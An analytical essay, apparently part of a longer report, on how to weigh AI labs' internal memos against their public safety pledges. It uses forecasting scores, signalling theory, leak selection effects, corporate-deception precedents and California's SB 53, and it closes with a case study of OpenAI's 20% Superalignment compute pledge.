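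The law punishes false statements to investors, which is a reason to check Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 for a safety budget. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, including $131 billion in available money and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, but no safety budget.

### When insiders supply both the prediction and the outcome

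Because outsiders see so little, the people who make a prediction often also report whether it came true. A company might promise a share of its compute to safety, decide which projects count as safety, and then announce that it has met the target. Critics' predictions can have the same problem. A researcher might write in a memo that management will deny the safety team resources, and a year later an article might report that it did, citing an anonymous employee who may be the same researcher.

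Counting sources doesn't help if they all come from the same organization. OpenAI described its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and its president and its chief scientist also posted about it on social media, but all three statements come from one company.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by defining terms in advance and relying on public events, such as releases and departures, or on someone who didn't make the prediction, to establish the outcome. When only insiders know the outcome, their admissions deserve more trust than claims that make them look good. OpenAI's answer about finishing outside tests late is fairly credible for this reason.

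Dean and Larsen suggest that labs report their compute figures in the safety frameworks that California's law obliges them to follow, and later in financial disclosures, where a false figure would carry real liability. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen admit that executives could still lie, and that staff could shift work between categories to meet a target without anyone intending to deceive.

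Another remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls for evaluators to have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are an early version of this. Their rules on publication and on settling disputes will determine how much outsiders learn.

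### A baseline and a score

A source is useful only if it helps us make a more accurate forecast than anyone could make without it. The simplest *baseline forecast* is that next year's share will equal this year's. This forecast is often hard to beat because large organisations usually change their budgets gradually.

For numerical forecasts, take the size of each error, ignoring its sign, and calculate:

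score = 1 − (source's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect source scores 1, a source that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below 0. Suppose a lab spent 5% of its compute on safety research this year. A public pledge promises 20% next year, while an internal memo implies 8%. The table shows two possible outcomes, with errors in percentage points.

| Actual share next year | Baseline error | Memo error | Memo score | Pledge error | Pledge score |
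|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 2 | −1 | 14 | −13 |
| 9% | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 11 | −1.75 |

The forecast based on the memo was more accurate than the one based on the pledge in both rows, but in the first row the baseline was more accurate than either. Without the baseline, that row would have looked like evidence that leaked documents improve forecasts.

Many forecasts have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a lab will hire an auditor by a certain date. The reader states a probability, and the error, called the *Brier score*, is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If a pledge persuades someone to put the chance at 90%, the error is 0.9², or 0.81, if the lab doesn't hire the auditor and 0.01 if it does. A baseline of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way.

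One case proves little, so it is better to add up the errors from many forecasts before comparing them. Adding them up also avoids dividing by zero when the baseline is exactly right. The reader must write down every forecast before learning the outcome. Because the reader chose the probabilities, a bad score may mean that the reader misread a memo that was good evidence.

### How far companies kept the White House commitments

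For yes-or-no pledges, a natural baseline is how often companies have kept similar promises. Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed estimate. They studied the 15 companies that accepted the White House commitments in 2023, along with Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models, and checked each against what the company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

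The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined that September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it describes. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with governments.

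Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves and gave a zero when they found nothing, so their results don't show that companies keep about half their promises. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret would score zero. They also excluded leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its own score by choosing what to publish.

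Other choices raised the scores. Fourteen companies received full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, though many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

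The study also can't show what the pledges changed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that wants to sell a model will describe its abilities anyway. A forecaster could have predicted this without reading any pledge. The 53% average is still a reasonable starting point for estimating how often outsiders will find public evidence that a company has kept a voluntary promise, though the starting point should be much lower for promises about security.

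### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers fewer companies but uses a wider range of evidence, including journalism and a survey. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

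The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where it finds that leaders' reassuring public messages don't match their commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also finds that four companies, including Anthropic, weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. This is good evidence against taking pledges at face value. But the institute didn't compare the pledges with internal statements, so memos may be just as unreliable.

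Panels like this one have other weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, and the institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

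The overall grade is a poor outcome measure for checking pledges because it is partly based on whether a company has made them. For instance, signing the Seoul commitments counts in a company's favour even if the company never publishes a framework. The risk assessment grades are more suitable, since the institute tells its reviewers to focus there on the assessments companies have carried out rather than on their promises.

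## Deciding how much a statement should count

A Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. Before then, a reader of a memo or pledge has to decide how far to change their existing estimate. The standard tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

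Take two hypotheses about a lab. A careful lab will give up revenue for safety when the two conflict, and a careless lab won't. Suppose 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would sign a general safety pledge. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. To use it, the reader needs *odds*, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

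A reader who started with a 50% chance that the lab is careful now has odds of 1.06 to 1, or a 51% chance. The pledge may be entirely sincere, but it barely changes the estimate because a careless lab would probably have signed it too.

Refusing to sign is more informative than signing. Only 5% of careful labs would refuse, against 10% of careless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the chance that the lab is careful drops from 50% to 33%. When a pledge is popular, it helps to check which labs did not sign.

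The starting estimate matters as much as the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 5 raises a 50% estimate to 83%, but a 20% estimate only to 56%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a memo is as evidence and still disagree about the lab's intentions.

Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several documents only if the documents are independent. Two independent memos with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 25, which raises a 50% probability to 96%. If the same unhappy manager wrote both memos about the same dispute, the second adds very little evidence.

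### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* is about employers who can't tell which applicants are productive, since every applicant claims to be. Spence showed that a degree can identify the productive ones even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get. Unproductive people then decide that the degree isn't worth the effort, so employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity.

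The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a release to do more testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million to any lab. Each week of delay costs a careless lab $30 million but a careful one only $15 million, because the careful lab values the test results themselves. A careless lab will imitate any delay shorter than 3.3 weeks (100 ÷ 30), while a careful lab will wait up to 6.7 weeks (100 ÷ 15). Outsiders can therefore infer that a lab is careful if it waits five weeks, but not if it waits only one, since either lab would accept a one-week delay.

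Even in a private memo, a chief executive can tell staff that safety comes first without giving anything up. Moving engineers from a product to safety testing this week does mean giving something up, so it is good evidence whether the chief executive announces it in a memo or in a blog post.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers *cheap talk*, the economists' term for messages that the speaker gives up nothing to send. They found that cheap talk can be informative, but only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and the listener has to estimate it. The speaker wants the estimate to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount, called the *bias*.

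Suppose a lab's safety effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lab wants listeners to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. If listeners believed exact figures, the lab would inflate them, so listeners can't trust exact figures. The most the lab can credibly convey is whether its effort is below or above 0.3. Listeners then estimate the middle of the range they are told, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A lab at exactly 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so labs on either side of 0.3 have no reason to lie. If the lab wants its effort overestimated by 0.25 or more, listeners can learn nothing from its statements.

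Inside a company, instructions are more credible than reassurances. An executive giving engineers instructions wants the work to go well, as they do, but an executive reassuring a worried safety team may mainly want its members to stay. Jan Leike has said that OpenAI's compute pledge helped retain staff. Letters meant to attract recruits have the same problem. One memo can contain both an instruction and a reassurance, and a reader should weigh them separately.

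### Audience costs

A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt the person who made it. James Fearon made this argument about international crises in 1994. A leader who makes a threat in public and then backs down loses support at home, and this *audience cost* discourages bluffing. In 1997 Fearon contrasted such costs with *sunk costs*, like those of mobilising troops, which a leader bears whatever happens next. A lab's pledge to halt training at some threshold relies on audience costs, because the lab is hurt only if it breaks the pledge, while the money it spends on hiring fifty testers is a sunk cost.

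In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied statistical learning to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to measure how actions, public statements and private statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions had the most influence, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier. If only audience costs mattered, private statements would have had less influence than public ones. Katagiri and Min argue that officials have too much information to sort through and that private messages are a more precise channel.

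The study is good evidence against the assumption that public statements always count for more than private ones. But it measured what persuaded the White House, not what correctly predicted Soviet behaviour. Diplomats also addressed their private messages to the other side, whereas a leaked memo was written for someone else.

Audience costs may also be smaller than the theory implies. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reported in 2011 that they had found hardly any in crises after 1945, partly because leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them. Companies can also avoid clear commitments by using phrases like the Seoul signatories' "sufficient resources", which make a broken promise hard to prove.

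Employees are also an audience for a lab's promises. If a chief executive promises a team more chips at an all-hands meeting and doesn't deliver, the team will notice before any journalist does, and some of its members may leave. Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2013 that even secret assurances between governments can be credible, because the recipient could embarrass the sender by revealing them. An employee could likewise reveal a specific promise in an internal email, so it deserves more weight than a vague reassurance in conversation. The risk to the person making the promise is smaller where confidentiality agreements and unsold shares discourage employees from leaving or speaking.

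### How leaks change the arithmetic

The calculations so far assume that the reader sees a typical document. Leaked memos aren't typical, and this *selection effect* can remove most of their weight as evidence.

Suppose 1% of memos at a careful lab are dismissive of safety, compared with 5% at a careless lab. If a reader could draw one memo at random and it was dismissive, the likelihood ratio would be 5, which would raise a 50% chance that the lab is careless to 83%.

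Suppose the lab has produced 1,000 memos, and employees leak 10% of the dismissive ones and none of the others. At a careful lab, each memo has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of being dismissive and leaked. The chance that at least one such memo leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a careless lab, it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The ratio falls to about 1.6, which puts the chance that the lab is careless at only 61%.

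The number of leaked memos is much more informative than the fact that any leaked. On these assumptions, a careful lab leaks one dismissive memo on average and a careless lab leaks five.

| What the reader knows | Probability at a careful lab | Probability at a careless lab | Likelihood ratio | Chance the lab is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One memo drawn at random is dismissive | 1% | 5% | 5 | 83% |
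| At least one dismissive memo has leaked | 63% | 99% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Exactly one has leaked | 37% | 3% | 0.09 | 8% |
| Exactly five have leaked | 0.3% | 18% | 58 | 98% |

Exactly one leaked memo counts in the lab's favour, because a careless lab would almost certainly have had more leaks. This holds only if the reader has seen every leak and knows how often employees leak such memos. Outsiders can only guess at that rate, and the estimate is sensitive to it. If employees leak 1% of dismissive memos, learning that at least one has leaked gives a ratio of 4.1 and an 81% estimate that the lab is careless. A damaging memo from a company that hardly ever leaks therefore deserves more weight than one from a company that leaks constantly.

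Leak rates may also differ between careful and careless labs. A careful lab probably employs more people who would be upset by a dismissive memo. Suppose the careful lab writes 10 such memos and its employees leak 20% of them, while the careless lab writes 50 and its employees leak 4%. Each lab then has two leaks on average, so a leak doesn't help the reader tell the labs apart.

These differences affect forecasts. Say a careful lab has a 60% chance of raising safety's share of compute next year and a careless one has a 20% chance. If a lab is equally likely to be either, the forecast is 40%. A dismissive memo drawn at random would lower it to 27%, but learning that at least one dismissive memo had leaked, at the original 10% leak rate, would lower it only to 36%.

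When only some internal documents become public, it is harder to infer a company's general attitude from one memo. This selection matters less for specific facts. If an authentic email records that a manager refused a safety team 1,000 chips in March, the refusal happened even if many friendlier emails stayed private.

### ExxonMobil and the tobacco archives

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) systematically compares an oil company's private and public statements. It covers 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed when they merged in 1999. Supran and Oreskes coded each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One of them coded every document, and both independently coded a random 36 as a check, agreeing on the overall position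 in 89% of those.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused climate change, among those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertisements in *The New York Times* | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertisements that took a position expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company misled the public, while its scientists contributed to climate research in journals few people read.

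The 80% figure for internal documents depends on how the study treated early doubts. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts that humans caused it in documents up to 1995, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, 61% of the internal documents with a position were mixed and only 17% simply acknowledged the problem. Nearly all of them predate the panel's 1990 report, while the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004. The internal documents were also only the 32 that had become public, not a random sample.

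ExxonMobil disputed the study. Vijay Swarup, one of its vice presidents, published a criticism in the same journal in 2020. *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises it, though the outlet, Inside Climate News, isn't neutral, since it had published many of the internal documents. Swarup objected that the study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's documents, and that it covered only a small share of the advertisements, selected by the campaign group Greenpeace. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that, by an industry-side researcher's count, 25 of the 36 advertisements predated the merger. Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic expert on coding texts. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, she argued that coders should be independent of the research and that the study's two authors had shown bias against the company.

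In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's review and that at most 4% of the companies' advertisements in the newspaper took any position on climate change. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that discussed the danger of warming. In an addendum the same year, they searched 1,448 advertisements and found that 72% of those taking a position between 1989 and 2004 expressed doubt, compared with 51% over all years.

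The objection about the merger had some force against the original study, because one company's advertisements can contradict another's memos without either company being two-faced. The addendum largely answers it by showing that 12 of the 16 advertisements that took a position from the merger up to 2004 still expressed doubt. Neuendorf's point about coders is fair, whoever paid for it, but the addendum doesn't resolve it, because assistants only filtered out irrelevant advertisements and the authors again coded the rest. Even so, according to the reply, Swarup did not challenge the coding of any of the 187 documents.

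The tobacco industry left a much larger archive. In 1954 American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". In 1963 the general counsel of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine is addictive, but in 1994 industry executives told Congress they didn't believe it was. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of documents, so readers don't have to rely on a handful that someone chose to leak. The archive still has gaps, because the companies had destroyed documents, as a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found in 2006 when she ruled that they had deceived the public for decades.

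The most useful lesson from these cases for judging AI labs is that private candour about a danger shows what people know but may not predict what they will spend. Exxon's scientists took warming seriously in the early 1980s, but Supran and Oreskes record that the company ended its major climate research projects in those years amid budget cuts. Anyone who forecast a growing research budget from the scientists' memos would have been wrong.

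Internal plans were probably better guides to what a company would do. An Exxon strategy document from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and ExxonMobil's advertisements did that for years after Exxon and Mobil merged. The example is an imperfect test, because the advertisements of the 1990s were Mobil's and outsiders saw the plan only much later. Still, a memo that tells named people to do something is a better basis for a forecast than one that describes a risk.

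The comparison is also limited because oil and tobacco companies played down the dangers of their products in public, while leaders of AI labs often emphasise theirs. Public warnings can also help a lab by making its products seem powerful or its leaders responsible. If a lab's internal memos contradict its public statements, the contradiction is therefore more likely to be about whether its safeguards and the resources behind them are adequate than about whether the danger exists. Outsiders also have no archive from any AI lab on the scale of the tobacco documents.

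### What legal penalties add

A penalty for false statements makes true ones more informative if it deters careless labs. Suppose 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would claim to have followed their own safety frameworks. If a new law deters half of those careless labs from making the claim, only 45% of careless labs still make it. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.06 to 2.1, and the probability that a lab making the claim is careful, starting from 50%, rises to 68%. If the law deters only a tenth of them, that probability is 54%.

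The oldest penalties of this kind protect investors. In the US, Rule 10b-5 forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as half-truths that mislead by omission. It covers both private share sales and public trading, but anyone suing under it must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The law is stricter about the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake in it. A figure for last year's safety spending would therefore deserve more trust in a document like Anthropic's S-1 filing than in a blog post. Zhipu's stock-exchange filings come under Hong Kong's rules.

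These laws are much less help with promises. Courts usually dismiss vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" as *puffery*, meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Companies also don't have to disclose everything. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that investors can't sue over pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements. So if a filing doesn't mention a safety budget, that is only weak evidence that the budget is small.

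New York's case against ExxonMobil shows how hard it can be to punish a company whose public figures differ from its internal ones. The state alleged that ExxonMobil told investors it used one estimate of the future cost of carbon emissions but used a lower one in its internal planning. CJR's *Exxon's snake oil* notes that New York asked for as much as $1.6 billion and lost. The law the state sued under doesn't require proof of intent, but in 2019 the judge found the state hadn't shown that the company's statements would have misled a reasonable investor.

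According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, California's SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making misleading claims about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely believed an unreasonable claim could still put the company in breach.

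The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely counts as large, with revenue of $500 million. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A fine this small will probably deter few careless labs by itself, though the publicity of a lawsuit might deter more.

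SB 53 also bans only false statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab could exaggerate its work on protecting children without breaking this law. A sincere promise about next year's compute isn't a false statement, even if the company later breaks it. But large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so if one wrote a minimum share of compute for safety into its framework, it would be legally bound by that minimum until it published a revision.

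Enforcement of these rules is hard to find so far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California in November 2026 as still making basic choices about implementation, such as which companies the policy should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. The state's first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, and they will be anonymous. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI, an omission that state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), so California's attorney general may not be the only official to test such rules.

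Until someone enforces the law, its main effect may be on what companies choose to discuss. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but large developers must still publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details.

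If a company is accused of misleading the public, an internal email that contradicts its public claim is strong evidence of bad faith, so lawyers will presumably advise executives to write fewer such emails. Stronger penalties for misleading the public could make public statements more reliable but leave outsiders with fewer candid memos to check them against.

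## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a large amount of compute for the team's area of research. The case is unusually useful for comparing private and public statements because people at OpenAI made both about the same compute, and several have since described how much the team received.

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Developers largely rely on people to judge a model's answers, then train the model to give the answers those people prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this method would fail for *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than humans, because people couldn't supervise it reliably. The new team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it at a very large scale to work out how to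 control more powerful systems. Its members aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to work on aligning superintelligence. The promise is hard to turn into a forecast, even though it has a number and a deadline.

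Filan (2023) asked Leike about the details the same month in *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Leike said that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had ordered. Anything OpenAI ordered after July 2023 therefore fell outside the pledge. When Filan asked whether the company would keep the same proportion as it grew, Leike said that it depended, and that the team might need much less or might have to ask for more.

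OpenAI also didn't say how fast it would provide the compute. According to a source close to the team in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year until a final year that supplied most of the total. The last schedule could have fit the research plan, which would need the most compute once the automated researcher existed. Leike expected building it to take about three years.

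OpenAI also left unclear who would receive the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike made a similar distinction in the interview when he first said the 20% was for "this effort", then corrected himself to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". But OpenAI also wrote that the team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. The most natural reading is that any team at OpenAI could use the compute, but only to work on aligning superintelligence.

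Nobody had the job of enforcing the pledge or reporting on it. Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its four-year research goal, but OpenAI didn't promise to report on the compute in the same way.

In July 2023, Leike, who co-led the team, also explained publicly why the figure was 20%. It had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but a much larger one would have made people ask whether the company could "actually realistically do this" while still training frontier models. He was therefore treating 20% as realistic.

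### What people said in private

Most of what outsiders know about the private side of the pledge comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. It includes several statements about alignment and the resources for it, from before and after the pledge.

The earliest evidence is an email Altman sent in late 2022 to a doctoral student at Berkeley who had co-written a paper on AI models that pretend to behave well. Altman wrote that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the alignment problem, perhaps as a prize for researchers around the world. The student took leave from his degree and joined OpenAI. In meetings in spring 2023, Altman stopped talking about the prize and argued for an in-house team instead.

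Altman controlled the budget and wrote this email before the outcome was known, so it is a fair test of private candour, but it was a poor predictor. He may have wanted to hire the recipient, and the words "thinking of" did not commit him to anything.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Leike emailed members of its board that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else", followed by making its models more capable, "with alignment and safety coming third". Farrow and Marantz don't give an exact date, but they place the email before the board dismissed Altman that November. The pledge came near the middle of those eight months, so Leike may have written the email before it, or after OpenAI had started refusing his team's requests.

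The email was an early warning about the pledge if he wrote it in the spring, but he may partly have been reporting refusals if he wrote it in the autumn. Either way, he was telling directors who could replace the chief executive about priorities he had seen at work, and he presumably hoped they would act. He gave no figures and did not control the budget.

When Leike complained about his team's compute, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Farrow and Marantz paraphrase her reply and don't date it, but she must have given it between the pledge in July 2023 and Leike's departure in May 2024. Leike had already found the compute lacking by then, so her reply couldn't have helped anyone predict the first refusals, though anyone who heard it could have predicted more of them.

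Murati's statement is still valuable evidence of how at least one senior executive regarded the promise. Kahn's sources said she took part in the decisions to refuse the team compute, so it is an admission by someone who helped control the budget. However, her word "never" concerns July 2023, and people revise their memories of what they once thought possible.

Not everything said inside the company pointed towards a shortfall. A former employee recalled Sutskever telling an all-hands meeting, at around the same time, that within a few years "basically everyone at this company has to switch to working on safety". Someone who had only a leaked recording of that meeting might have forecast a rising safety budget, but Sutskever was describing what he thought the danger required, and he didn't decide alone how OpenAI allocated its chips.

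Leike told Farrow and Marantz for their 2026 article that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool." He had long since left for Anthropic, a competitor, so the remark is a recollection given to the press rather than an internal statement. It describes the pledge's effect but doesn't establish that OpenAI's leaders made the promise to keep people.

### What the team received

Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. The team had existed for less than one of its four planned years.

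In posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reports that he also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. These posts describe the outcome, but they are consistent with the ranking he had given the board privately.

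Kahn published a fuller account four days after the resignation, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said the company routinely rejected the team's flex requests, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said a lack of compute had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

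The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then stopped helping to run the team, which left it without the only member influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the dismissal caused the shortage, someone who trusted the pledge in July could attribute its failure to bad luck. Murati's reply suggests that the shortage began earlier, though the dismissal may well have made it worse.

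Two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The four people may include some of Kahn's half-dozen, and because the team was so small, it is safer to treat the two articles as one body of testimony than as ten independent accounts. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and the people who felt most wronged probably had the strongest reason to talk. No budget document has confirmed the figure. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and an executive on the other side of the dispute reportedly conceded the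 main point. The claim that the team got far less compute from OpenAI than it expected is therefore well supported, though the exact percentage is less certain.

Leike's forecast of the team's size was much closer. The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and he thought it might have 30 by the end of the year. After some departures, it had about 25 when it closed. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so the team's size overstates how many people OpenAI added to alignment work. The number of staff also didn't reveal the team's shortage of chips.

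### How much 20% amounts to

A share of 1% to 2% does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its 20% promise, because the two percentages have different denominators. Farrow and Marantz's sources measured the team's share of all the company's compute, while OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. The pledge is then 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly over four years. Suppose also that the company's total compute doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The table shows the share of each year's compute that OpenAI would owe under four readings of the pledge.

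| Reading of the pledge | Total owed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Does 1–2% in year 1 fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 300 units | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for four years | 80 units | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 20 units | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | Yes |
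| 20 units, with 17 of them in the last year | 20 units | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | No |

OpenAI's wording rules out the first reading, though it is the one many people remember. The second matches "20% each year for four years" in Kahn's article. The third is the smallest commitment that would still have let the team expect steady support. Under that reading, a team given 1% to 2% would have received between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due in the first year. So low a share is consistent with the promise only under the fourth reading. OpenAI may have had such a schedule in mind, but if so, it seems to have told nobody on the team.

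Kahn's evidence alone can't show which of these readings is right. His sources confirmed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That would also be true of a team receiving compute at an even pace of 5 units a year, which would have had about 4 of its 20 units after ten months. The later estimate of 1% to 2% is stronger evidence that OpenAI was behind even that pace.

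Growth makes the narrow readings much easier to satisfy. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would use 1,500 units over the four years, so a team given 1.5% each year would receive 22.5 units, more than the company had promised. If total compute had stayed at 100 units a year, the same 1.5% would have produced only 6. A pledge tied to a fixed amount can become a tiny share of a fast-growing company's compute, even if the company honours it in full.

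The invented numbers start out close to the real ones. Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or 5% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The company's plans have since grown. In a January 2026 letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, which averages $175 billion a year, or about $1 billion every two days.

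Murati's reply is puzzling because the literal promise was small. Giving up 5% of one year's compute would have been painful for a company short of chips, but possible. She may have understood the pledge as a fifth of the chips OpenAI actually had, which is the second reading in the table. If so, the people refusing the requests thought they were falling much further short of the pledge than its wording implies.

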